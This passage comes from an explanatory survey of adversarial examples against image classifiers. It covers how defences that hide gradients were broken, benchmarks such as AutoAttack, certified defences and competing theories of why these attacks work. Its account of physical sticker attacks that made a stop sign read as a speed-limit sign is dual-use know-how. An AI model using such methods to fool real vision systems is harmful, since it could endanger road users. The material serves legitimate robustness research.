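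A gradient can also vanish or explode when a defence performs a long chain of calculations before classifying the image. PixelDefend, for example, uses a model of what natural images look like to clean up each input. Athalye and colleagues substituted a simpler calculation for this step when estimating the gradient, and robust accuracy fell from 46% to 9%.

Developers can check for hidden gradients with a few comparisons. A many-step attack should do better than a single-step attack, and an attacker with full access to the model should do better than one without. Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Allowing larger changes to the image should help the attacker, and with no limit the attack should succeed every time, because the attacker can replace the whole picture. If a defence fails any of these checks, the attack is probably not working properly.

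The developers' own results for thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training failed one of the checks. Robust accuracy was 80% under their white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial examples made for a different model. The attack by Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves on its own. The hidden gradient had also weakened the attack used in adversarial training, so the network learned from poor adversarial examples.

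The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. The 2017 method kept 47% robust accuracy, in line with its original result. The other kept 15% at half the perturbation budget, close to the 16% its developers had reported.

### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, using knowledge of how it works. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that hardly any developers tested their defences this way in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To see whether better testing had produced better defences, Tramèr and colleagues attacked 13 recent ones from three leading conferences. They defeated all 13, often reducing accuracy to that of an undefended model. They contacted every team beforehand, and all agreed that the attacks worked except one, which did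 not reply.

One of the 13 defences, k-Winners-Take-All, is designed to hide its gradient. In each layer, it keeps the k largest outputs and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are among the largest, so the loss jumps up and down as the image changes, and the gradient at any point is accurate only for a minute distance around it. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had a reported robust accuracy of 50.0%. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations at each step of their attack. Robust accuracy fell to 0.16%, so this defence had also made adversarial training less effective.

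Another defence tried to detect adversarial examples instead of labelling them correctly. It added random noise to each image and rejected the image if the label scores shifted too much. Its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of adversarial examples. Two attacks produce examples that are easy to detect this way. The Carlini-Wagner attack tends to stop just past the border between two labels, where noise easily changes the label back, and projected gradient descent tends to produce unusually high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for a perturbation that gave the altered image the same raw scores as a real photograph from another class. Once the attack could also withstand random noise, the detector caught none of the altered images, though it mistakenly rejected some ordinary ones.

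A third defence combined three networks and added so much randomness that it mislabelled 5% to 10% of unaltered images on any given try. An attacker could succeed by submitting the same picture until the defence mislabelled it.

The attacks that worked were simpler than the ones the developers had tried, and Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. They had to analyse each defence separately, because no single attack would have defeated all 13. They concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

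### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein automated as much of the testing as they could with AutoAttack, also from 2020, which runs four attacks and has no settings for the user to choose. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) lists the attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size and differ in the loss they maximise. A third searches for the nearest image that the classifier labels differently. The fourth, Square Attack, changes randomly chosen squares of the image and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients, so it can succeed against defences that hide them. An image counts towards a classifier's score only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four attacks.

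Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published defences that did not use randomness. According to Khan and colleagues, robust accuracy was lower than the developers had reported in all but one case. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 defences and more than 30 for eight. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, has since ranked defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, ending comparisons in which each team chose its own attack.

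AutoAttack can prove that a defence is weak but not that it is strong, because a better adaptive attack may exist. For example, some defences add noise to a picture, then use a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to remove the noise along with any perturbation. Talluri reports that two research teams independently found that these defences collapsed once attackers computed the gradients correctly and accounted for the randomness.

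The testing software can be wrong too. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared 102 attacks on nine networks. They scored each attack across all perturbation budgets by how close it came to the best result of any attack. One of AutoAttack's components scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. The differences often came from details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss function. Someone using the second library would have overestimated the robustness of every model they tested.

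### The cost in clean accuracy

In the seven years after the 2017 paper, the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from about 46% to 75%. Nearly all the leading models use some form of adversarial training, with larger networks, more training images and modified loss functions. TRADES, a popular loss function from 2019, is the sum of the ordinary loss on the unaltered image and a weight, β, times the largest change an attack can make to the network's output probabilities. A higher β usually increases robustness and lowers clean accuracy.

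Papers on defences usually report clean and robust accuracy but seldom give an ordinary classifier's accuracy for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) added this comparison for the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, the newest from 2024. The table gives the clean and robust accuracy of the most robust model in each test. The last column gives the difference in clean accuracy between a defended model and an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, averaged over all the models in that test.

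| Test | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model | Average gap to matched design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | 98 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget of 0.5 | 20 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | 38 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 | 30 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

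The most robust CIFAR-10 model mislabels 6.4% of unaltered images, about 13 times the 0.5% that the best ordinary model mislabels. It still mislabels about a quarter of the test images under attack. The gap in accuracy on unaltered images is much larger on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. The ImageNet figures are for a perturbation budget half as large, so the 62.1% robust accuracy there would presumably be lower at 8/255.

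Comparing a defended model with the best ordinary model overstates how much adversarial training itself lowers accuracy, because the two models may have quite different designs. On CIFAR-10, the average defended model is 12.0 points behind the best ordinary model but only 7.6 points behind an ordinary model of matching design.

The matching is rough because, for about half of the models, Bunzel could not find a published figure for an ordinary network of exactly the same design and used a related one. Some of the largest defended networks on CIFAR-10 are therefore matched with a smaller ordinary network, which may understate the gap. With exact matches only, the gap is 7.9 points for CIFAR-10 and 14.0 points for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 figure is lower than the one in the table, but it rests on only ten models.

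Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, and whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how likely someone is to attack the system. Adversarial training has some benefit even without attackers. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 229 models and measured how often each kept the correct label under random perturbations. Adversarial training usually improved this figure more than methods designed for random perturbations did. But those methods preserved more clean accuracy, so they may suit a system that faces noise without attackers.

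### How far scale can go

The CIFAR-10 training set has only 50,000 images, and adversarially trained networks overfit it badly. Developers therefore add synthetic images from generative models. Bartoldson and colleagues studied how much more data and larger networks could achieve. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images, from generators of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

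L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The other letters are constants they estimated from the training runs, and β is not the weight from TRADES. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. In their version, B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic images, so the formula can predict what would happen if the images were perfect.

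The quality of synthetic training images affects how developers should use extra computing power. With the worst image generator, it was best to use most of it to enlarge the network. With a good one, it was best to increase the size of the network and the number of images at roughly the same rate. Bartoldson and colleagues used these findings to train a model on 300 million synthetic images, and it reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, three points above the previous record.

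The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, even with unlimited perfect images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. This is several hundred million times the computing used for the 74% model, so most of the improvement would have to come from better algorithms.

To find out why there should be a limit, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people some of the altered images that had fooled their best model. They estimated that people, too, would get only about 90% of attacked images right, because in about 10% of cases the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. For example, people no longer agreed that one picture of a horse showed a horse. A model that gives such an image the same label as people do is marked wrong, so 100% is the wrong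 target for this test.

This is surprising because the budget was chosen to keep the changes hard to notice. One reason is that the pictures are tiny and some are ambiguous even before the attack. Another is that the attack targeted a robust model. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which perturbations made for ordinary networks fooled people only when they had little time to look, while perturbations made for robust networks were more effective. This may be because a robust network ignores most meaningless patterns, so an attacker has to change something that people also use to recognise the object.

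The two estimates of 90% are more credible together because they come from different methods. But the first extrapolates far beyond any network yet trained, and the second comes from a small study. If they are about right, the best model on RobustBench is about 15 points below the practical maximum, not 25. Bartoldson and colleagues propose changing the attacks so that they produce only images that still fit their labels.

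Larger datasets might also make classifiers more robust without any adversarial training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They used black-box attacks with no limit on the size of the change, such as drawing translucent patterns over the picture, pasting in other objects or adding blur. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly labelled images that the model mislabelled after the change.

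On average, the success rate was 3.2 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in training data, which amounts to only about 13 points across the whole range from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. It was 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in model size. Models with more parameters also tended to have more training data, so these two figures partly measure the same thing.

The quality of the data seemed to matter more than the amount. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3%. Its developers had selected its training images carefully, and models trained on about 155 times as much data did slightly worse. These results aren't comparable with robust accuracy at 8/255, because the attackers had no access to the models and could make obvious changes. Six volunteers averaged over 93% accuracy on images with the translucent patterns, even when the patterns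 were most opaque, so unreadable images don't explain the models' remaining errors in this test.

### Randomised smoothing

Even the best attack cannot show that no adversarial example exists. A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation below a stated size changes the output. The most widely applicable kind is randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues put into its standard form in 2019. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe how it works with almost any existing network:

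1. Make a copy of the image and add random noise to every value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Record the label that the network gives the noisy copy.
3. Repeat this many times with new noise, and return the most common label.
4. From the counts, calculate p, a lower limit on how often the network would choose this label if the process went on forever.

The steps together form a new, "smoothed" classifier. If p is more than one half, no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

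σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change its label. Φ⁻¹ is the function that turns a share of the normal distribution into a number of standard deviations. For example, 90% of the distribution lies below a point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

The noisy copies form a cloud of points around the image, and at least 90% of the cloud lies in the region where the network returns "horse". A perturbation moves the whole cloud in some direction. The worst case is a flat border directly across its path, with 90% of the cloud on the near side. The centre of the cloud is then 1.28 standard deviations (1.28σ) from the border, and the attacker has to move it that far before "horse" loses its majority. If the border had any other shape, the attacker would have to move the cloud at least as far. The argument doesn't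 depend on how the network works or how the attacker searches, so hiding or revealing the gradient makes no difference.

The certified radius can be larger if the other votes are split among several labels. If "horse" gets at least 70% of the votes and no other label gets more than 10%, the general formula gives a radius of 0.45 for the same σ, instead of 0.26.

The guarantee takes a lot of computing. Suppose the user accepts a 0.1% chance that p is too high. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, p is 0.993 and the radius is 2.5σ. If all of 100,000 copies do, the radius is only 3.8σ. A larger σ gives a larger radius for the same p, but it makes the pictures harder to recognise, so p tends to fall.

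The radius of 0.64 is also too small for the standard CIFAR-10 test, which allows perturbations with an ℓ2 size of up to 1.74. To rule these out with a σ of 0.5, p would have to be at least 0.99975. A radius of 0.64 guarantees protection when every value changes by just under 3/255.

Other certification methods avoid random sampling. Interval bound propagation calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values each number in the network could take under any permitted perturbation. If the predicted label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest, no permitted perturbation can change the prediction. But the method takes too much time and memory for large networks.

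Another approach is to limit how much the network can magnify differences between inputs. If it can magnify them by at most a factor of L, and the final layer tolerates changes of size ε, the whole classifier tolerates changes of size ε/L. Khan and colleagues proved a version of this for classifiers that compare an image with stored examples. However, they encouraged the limit during training by testing random perturbations, which can't prove that it always holds. They therefore describe their networks' robustness as empirical rather than certified.

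### What a certificate is worth

Cullen and colleagues argue that certification does not yet make systems secure. A certificate gives a distance within which the label stays the same, but it doesn't show that the label is correct. A classifier that calls every image a horse would get a certificate of unlimited size. An image that someone has already altered can also have a certificate, which then guarantees that a wrong label is stable. This problem doesn't arise in academic tests, because researchers know the correct labels, but a deployed system has only the image it receives.

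Cullen and colleagues also point out that attackers need not limit themselves to the kind of change the certificate measures, and could, for instance, rotate the picture. Certificates may also help attackers who can see them, by showing how much they need to change the picture, so the researchers recommend that only trusted users have access to them. More broadly, they worry that people who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other security measures.

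A defender of certification can accept most of this and still argue that a certificate is useful for a received image. Suppose the certificate has a radius of 0.64 and an attacker can change an image by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 distance. The original image is then within the certified radius of the received one, so the smoothed classifier would have given it the same label. That label may be wrong, but the attacker did not cause the mistake. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction stays constant against an attacker with such a limit, so their objection is strongest when the limit is unknown.

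Certification also gives researchers a lower limit on robust accuracy (apart from a small chance of sampling error), which attacks cannot provide. They calculate it by counting the images in a labelled test set that the model classifies correctly with a large enough certified radius. Better attacks will not reduce this limit. Together with the upper limit from AutoAttack, it gives a range for the true robust accuracy. Cullen and colleagues agree that partial protection is better than none, but think the way researchers present certificates makes misplaced confidence likely.

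## Training on mislabelled images: why adversarial examples exist

Researchers can attack and defend classifiers without knowing why adversarial examples exist, but how to get rid of them depends on the cause. If adversarial examples come from flaws in training, better training might remove them. If they come from patterns that help with classification, a classifier trained only for accuracy will keep learning those patterns.

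In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that such patterns cause much of models' vulnerability to adversarial examples. Their main evidence was a classifier that learned to recognise ordinary photographs even though all its training images looked mislabelled.

### The experiment

They used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet that they grouped into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects. The procedure was the same for both:

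1. Train an ordinary classifier on the correctly labelled training images.
2. Take one of these images, for example of a dog, and choose a target label, such as "frog".
3. Use projected gradient descent to find a small perturbation that makes the classifier label the image "frog". The ℓ2 budget was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for the larger ImageNet photographs.
4. Put the altered image in a new training set with the label "frog", although people still see a dog.
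5. Do this for every training image, then train a new classifier on the new set alone and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

In one version, each target label was chosen at random. In the other, the target was the next label in the list, so every dog was labelled "frog" and every cat "deer". The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
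|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next label in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would get about 10% of the CIFAR-10 images right. The 43.7% is the more striking of the CIFAR-10 results because every training image that looked like a dog to people was labelled "frog". A classifier that learned only from what people can see would call the dogs in the test set frogs, and score close to zero. The new classifier did better, so it must have learned something about real frogs from the faint perturbations added to pictures of dogs.

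### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. Suppose there are two classes, with y = 1 for cats and y = −1 for dogs, and the feature f averages zero over all the images. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as y:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robust if this remains true after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted perturbation for each image:

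E[min y · f(x + δ)] > 0, with the minimum over all permitted δ

A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can make its average correlation with the correct label negative. Suppose a prominent feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by up to 0.1. A cat's value falls to 0.9 at worst, which still clearly indicates a cat. A faint texture that measures 0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs is just as reliable on unaltered images, but the same shift can turn a cat's 0.05 into −0.05. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between the two features, because both predict the label.

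This could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that changes those features in one network changes them in others. Ilyas and colleagues tested five network designs and found that the original adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from the mislabelled images.

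If non-robust features cause the problem, removing them from the training images should produce a robust classifier without adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues approximated this removal using an adversarially trained network. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they started from an unrelated image, adjusted its pixels until the network's last hidden layer had nearly the same values as for the original, and gave the result the original's label. Ordinary training on these new images gave a robust accuracy of 48.2% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, compared with 4.5% for ordinary training on the original images and 82.5% for adversarial training.

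The gap between 48.2% and 82.5% widens under a stronger attack. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and reported robust accuracy of 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. It also found that the supposedly robust images still contained non-robust features, which would explain the gap.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the finding to medical images. But non-robust features may be less useful outside the kind of training that Ilyas and colleagues studied. *Natural Jammers* (2026) cites a 2023 argument that these features help only when a model learns from labelled examples. The paper also identifies unaltered test images on which robust models do better than ordinary ones, apparently because non-robust features mislead the ordinary models.

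### Objections to the experiment

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that the perturbations might also alter robust features slightly. In the random-label version, an image's visible content has no relation to its new label, so a classifier can learn from even a slight change towards the target. Goh trained a simple classifier that could use only ten robust features. After training on the random-label set, it classified 23.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so robust features account for some of the accuracy in that version. After training on the next-label set, it classified only 6.8% correctly, which is worse than guessing. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the accuracy in the next-label version.

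Another critic, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new classifier was copying the original one. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that it couldn't be copying parameters, because the experiment also worked when the two networks had different designs. They agreed that it might be copying features, which was their own hypothesis. Copied features would improve its accuracy on ordinary test images only if they were useful for classifying those images.

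The most important objection came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who made adversarial examples that don't behave like features. At each step, the attack changed the image so as to lower the sum of two losses:

L(f, target label) + average of L(fᵢ, correct label)

Here f is the network under attack, and the fᵢ are ten other networks of the same design. The attack searched for a perturbation that fooled f but left the others unaffected. At a budget of 8/255, it succeeded against f 98.6% of the time, but against a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary projected gradient descent succeeded 99.6% and 52.1% of the time, respectively.

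Nakkiran then repeated the next-label experiment with these images. The new classifier got only 2.5% of ordinary test images right, compared with 23.7% when the images came from projected gradient descent. It gave 75.9% of test images the next label in the list, so it had learned from the images' visible content rather than the perturbations.

Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data contain no fragile patterns. The task was to tell all-white images from all-black ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. A network that stopped training early was robust, but one that trained long enough to memorise the wrong labels misclassified almost every test image after a change of 0.01.

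Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results and replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features. If so, fixing the bugs in a model will not be enough to eliminate adversarial examples. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples did not transfer to other models and that a new classifier trained on them learned nothing, which fits their explanation of transfer.

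So both kinds of adversarial example exist. Crawford and colleagues estimated how common each is by showing every image, before and after an attack, to four more networks trained in the same way as the one under attack. If these networks' outputs changed as though the image now belonged to another class, the attack had probably used non-robust features that the networks shared. If their outputs barely changed, the attack had exploited a quirk of one network. Quirks accounted for a sizeable share of successful attacks at small perturbation budgets, but most attacks at larger budgets used non-robust features.

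The quirks were also easier to disrupt. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the target label. Only 4% of examples made with Nakkiran's method did, and 86% went back to the original label.

### Too little data

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) suggested a more hopeful explanation, that adversarial examples exist because classifiers have not seen enough training examples. They analysed a simple classification problem with d input values, in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier but a robust one takes on the order of √d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, for which √d is about 55.

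Roughly, a classifier that learns from one noisy example gives slightly wrong weights to many inputs, and an attacker can make these small errors add up, as in the linearity explanation. With more examples, the noise in the weights averages out. Schmidt and colleagues proved that the gap exists for every training algorithm and type of model, and found a similar gap in experiments on images.

If this is the main cause, the problem is fixable, and robust accuracy should keep rising as developers add data. The data may not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the loss under attack into one part that measures accuracy on ordinary images and another that measures how stable the classifier's predictions are when the images change. Measuring stability requires no labels, and training on extra unlabelled images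 improved robust accuracy on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Recent CIFAR-10 records set using synthetic images are further evidence that more data helps.

But *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that more training data can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models on new data. A shortage of data also doesn't explain why perturbations added to images of dogs would help a classifier learn to recognise real frogs, since errors caused by a small sample should not help it classify new images.

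Ilyas and colleagues, three of whom had worked with Schmidt on the earlier paper, see the two explanations as compatible. A classifier that has to ignore non-robust features gets less information from each image, so it needs more images.

### Ordinary errors seen close up

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that adversarial examples are unsurprising given how many mistakes classifiers make on noisy images. Their argument uses the same geometry as randomised smoothing. If noise with standard deviation σ makes a classifier mislabel a share μ of an image's noisy copies, and the border between right and wrong labels is flat, the border's distance from the original image is

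d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

With σ at 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is much further from the original, at 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. So if 1% of random changes of size 5.5 cause errors, a change of size 0.23 in the right direction will also cause one.

Borders in real networks are not exactly flat, but when Ford and colleagues attacked several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, they found the nearest errors at about the distances this formula predicts. A theorem shows that, for a border of any shape, at least half of the noisy copies of an image are within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. With σ at 0.1, raising this limit to 0.5 would require an error rate of no more than about one in 3.5 million.

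If this explanation is right, resistance to noise and resistance to attack should improve together. Adversarial training did reduce errors on noisy images, and training on noisy images gave some protection against attacks. Several published defences that had only hidden their gradients did not improve performance on noisy images, so a noise test could have exposed them. One adversarially trained MNIST network, however, resisted small perturbations without handling noise any better. The link also doesn't extend to every kind of image damage, since adversarial training lowered accuracy on images with severely altered contrast from about 85% to 55%.

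If Ford and colleagues are right, fixing adversarial examples means almost eliminating errors on noisy images, which is hard even when developers train for it. A CIFAR-10 network trained on noisy images classified 99.9% of its training images correctly, but only 77.5% of test images with the same noise. Ilyas and colleagues object that this account doesn't explain why models make errors on noisy images. Non-robust features could cause both these errors and adversarial examples, since noise easily obscures a faint pattern.

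### Superposition

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) looked for the cause in how networks store information. In their account, a feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, the numbers that the layer computes. A layer with 20 numbers can store 20 features in perpendicular directions, so that none affects another. It can store more if the directions are not all perpendicular, which researchers call superposition. Superposition works well as long as only a few features are active at a time.

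An attacker can activate many overlapping features at once. Suppose one feature overlaps with 50 others by 0.1 each, and the attacker raises each of those 50 by 0.02. The first feature's activation then rises by 50 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.1, although the attacker never changed it directly. The arithmetic is the same as in the linearity explanation, but here the overlaps determine which small changes add up.

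Gorton and Lewis tested this on a toy network that compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then tries to reconstruct them:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a 20-by-100 table of weights, b is a list of adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In a network this small, researchers could measure superposition directly as the number of features stored per hidden unit.

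They then tested whether changing superposition affected robustness, and the reverse. To change superposition, they trained 30 networks on inputs in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time. When features were rarer, the networks stored more of them, and attacks did more damage. The main exception was a dip in vulnerability when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. To increase robustness, they used adversarial training, which also reduced the number of features per hidden unit.

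They had only indirect evidence for a real network. They used versions of ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, adversarially trained at different budgets. Since nobody can count the features in such a network directly, they used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of learned features. The autoencoders rebuilt activations more accurately for the more robust versions, which suggests less superposition. Attacks also activated more of these features, raising the average number active in the final stage from 126 to 351.

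Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they had no way to manipulate superposition in ResNet18. They could show that adversarial training appears to reduce superposition, but not whether reducing it would make the network more robust, or how much of the network's vulnerability superposition explains.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, came closer to such a test. In an artificial task, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded when the network had enough dimensions to keep its classes apart. They then put a narrow layer just before the final step of an image classifier, which forced the directions for different classes to overlap. An attack that makes the classifier label a truck as a car should then change the scores for unrelated classes, such as ships and horses, in a pattern predictable from the overlaps.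 On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual patterns was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class.

The low figure suggests that overlap between classes explains little about attacks on a network with enough room, although earlier layers could still have superposition. When Stevinson and colleagues strengthened weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79 even without a narrow layer. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

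Superposition lets a network do the work of a much larger one. If it is the main cause of adversarial examples, Gorton and Lewis expect that a network can't become robust without giving up some of that capacity. This would also help explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy.

### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these causes could operate together, and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes a link between two of them. Elimadi gave a similar toy network 30 strong features and 70 faint ones. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 faint features, which reduced superposition because the network had fewer features to store. But the set-up made this outcome likely, because the attack budget was several times larger than the highest value a faint feature could take.

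A more decisive experiment would reduce superposition in a full-sized image classifier without changing its training data or clean accuracy. If superposition is the main cause, the classifier should become much more robust without adversarial training. If useful but fragile patterns are the main cause, it should remain vulnerable, and a new classifier should still be able to learn from its mislabelled adversarial examples.

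Researchers could test the data explanation by adding real images while keeping the network and training method fixed. If a shortage of data is the main cause, the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks should approach their clean accuracy as the dataset grows. The non-robust features explanation predicts that ordinary training will produce vulnerable networks however large the dataset is, because the new images contain the same fragile patterns. Zimmerli and colleagues found that much larger datasets helped only slightly, which fits this prediction, but they used different attacks and did not hold the models fixed.

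A network that resists small perturbations but still makes many errors in noise is evidence against the noise explanation. The MNIST network does this on an easy task, and more such networks on harder tasks would count against noise as a general explanation.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) suggest that a fix is still far off. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 network gave a chosen label with over 90% confidence. For an ordinary network, these images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. The images that the network confidently classifies as cats therefore fill so much of the space that almost any picture is close to one of them.

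Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had fewer such dimensions. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that reducing their number would make a network robust. Even the most robust networks had about 250, and most of the images they confidently labelled still looked like noise to people, though a few were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer.

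## Stickers on stop signs: attacks in the physical world

The attacks described so far change the numbers that go into a classifier. Someone at a road junction can't change those numbers directly, but can alter the sign that a car's camera photographs. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a classifier labelled it a 45 mph speed-limit sign. The target was a research classifier that the team had built, not the system in any car, although news reports presented the result as a way to confuse self-driving cars and it became a common example in policy writing.

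### The stop-sign study

The main classifier recognised 17 common American signs, with 91% accuracy on unaltered signs. The attack was white-box. The researchers photographed the altered sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They tried the widest angles only at 5 feet, and at 25 feet or more they photographed the sign only from straight ahead.

They also mounted a smartphone on a car and drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph, starting the recording about 250 feet away. They classified every tenth frame of the video. The table shows how often the classifier gave the label they wanted. The second classifier was trained on German signs, with American stop signs substituted for the German ones.

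| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Fixed positions | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign, with subtle changes | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American signs | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

Some of the attacks succeeded by narrow margins. From 5 feet away and 15 degrees to the side, the classifier gave the sign with abstract-art stickers a 39% probability of being a speed-limit sign and a 30% probability of being a stop sign.

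The researchers also cropped every image by hand to match the sign position the attack was designed for. When they cropped the images more randomly, the abstract-art stickers produced the intended label about 70% of the time on the first classifier and 60% on the second. The classifiers still mislabeled the sign in at least 90% of cases, which could be dangerous on a road.

### Surviving changes of view and light

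A sticker on a sign looks different in every frame, whereas a perturbation in an image file stays as the attacker made it. As a car approaches, the sign grows from a few pixels to much of the picture, and its shape changes with the angle. Sun and shade alter its colours. The camera may not register a faint change, and a printer cannot reproduce every colour. The attacker cannot control the background. One misleading frame may achieve little, because a car is likely to compare several frames before it acts.

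Eykholt and colleagues dealt with this by searching for one pattern that worked across many views. Their method minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ + N + average of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), t)

δ is the perturbation, and M is a mask that removes any part of it outside the areas chosen for stickers. The first term penalises large changes, and λ sets how much they count. N is a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce. The last term averages J, the loss for the target label t, over many images xᵢ of the sign. Some are real photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different light, and others have artificial changes in cropping and brightness. Tᵢ turns and resizes the masked perturbation to fit each image.

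The averaging is similar to the method that defeated defences based on random resizing. The resulting pattern may not be the best for any single photograph, but it should keep working as the view changes.

To decide where the stickers should go, the researchers first let the perturbation cover the whole sign, with an ℓ1 penalty that concentrated the changes in the most vulnerable areas. They then restricted the mask to those areas and recomputed the pattern. They made the stickers look like graffiti because people are used to seeing it on signs and ignore it.

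### From a classifier to a car

A car needs a detector, which has to find the sign in the whole scene as well as classify it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) tested detectors on data that Eykholt's team had shared and found that the altered signs did not fool them. Eykholt and colleagues soon reported that an improved version of their attack fooled a detector. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes several such exchanges in these years, in which some researchers demonstrated physical attacks and others found that the attacks failed under realistic conditions.

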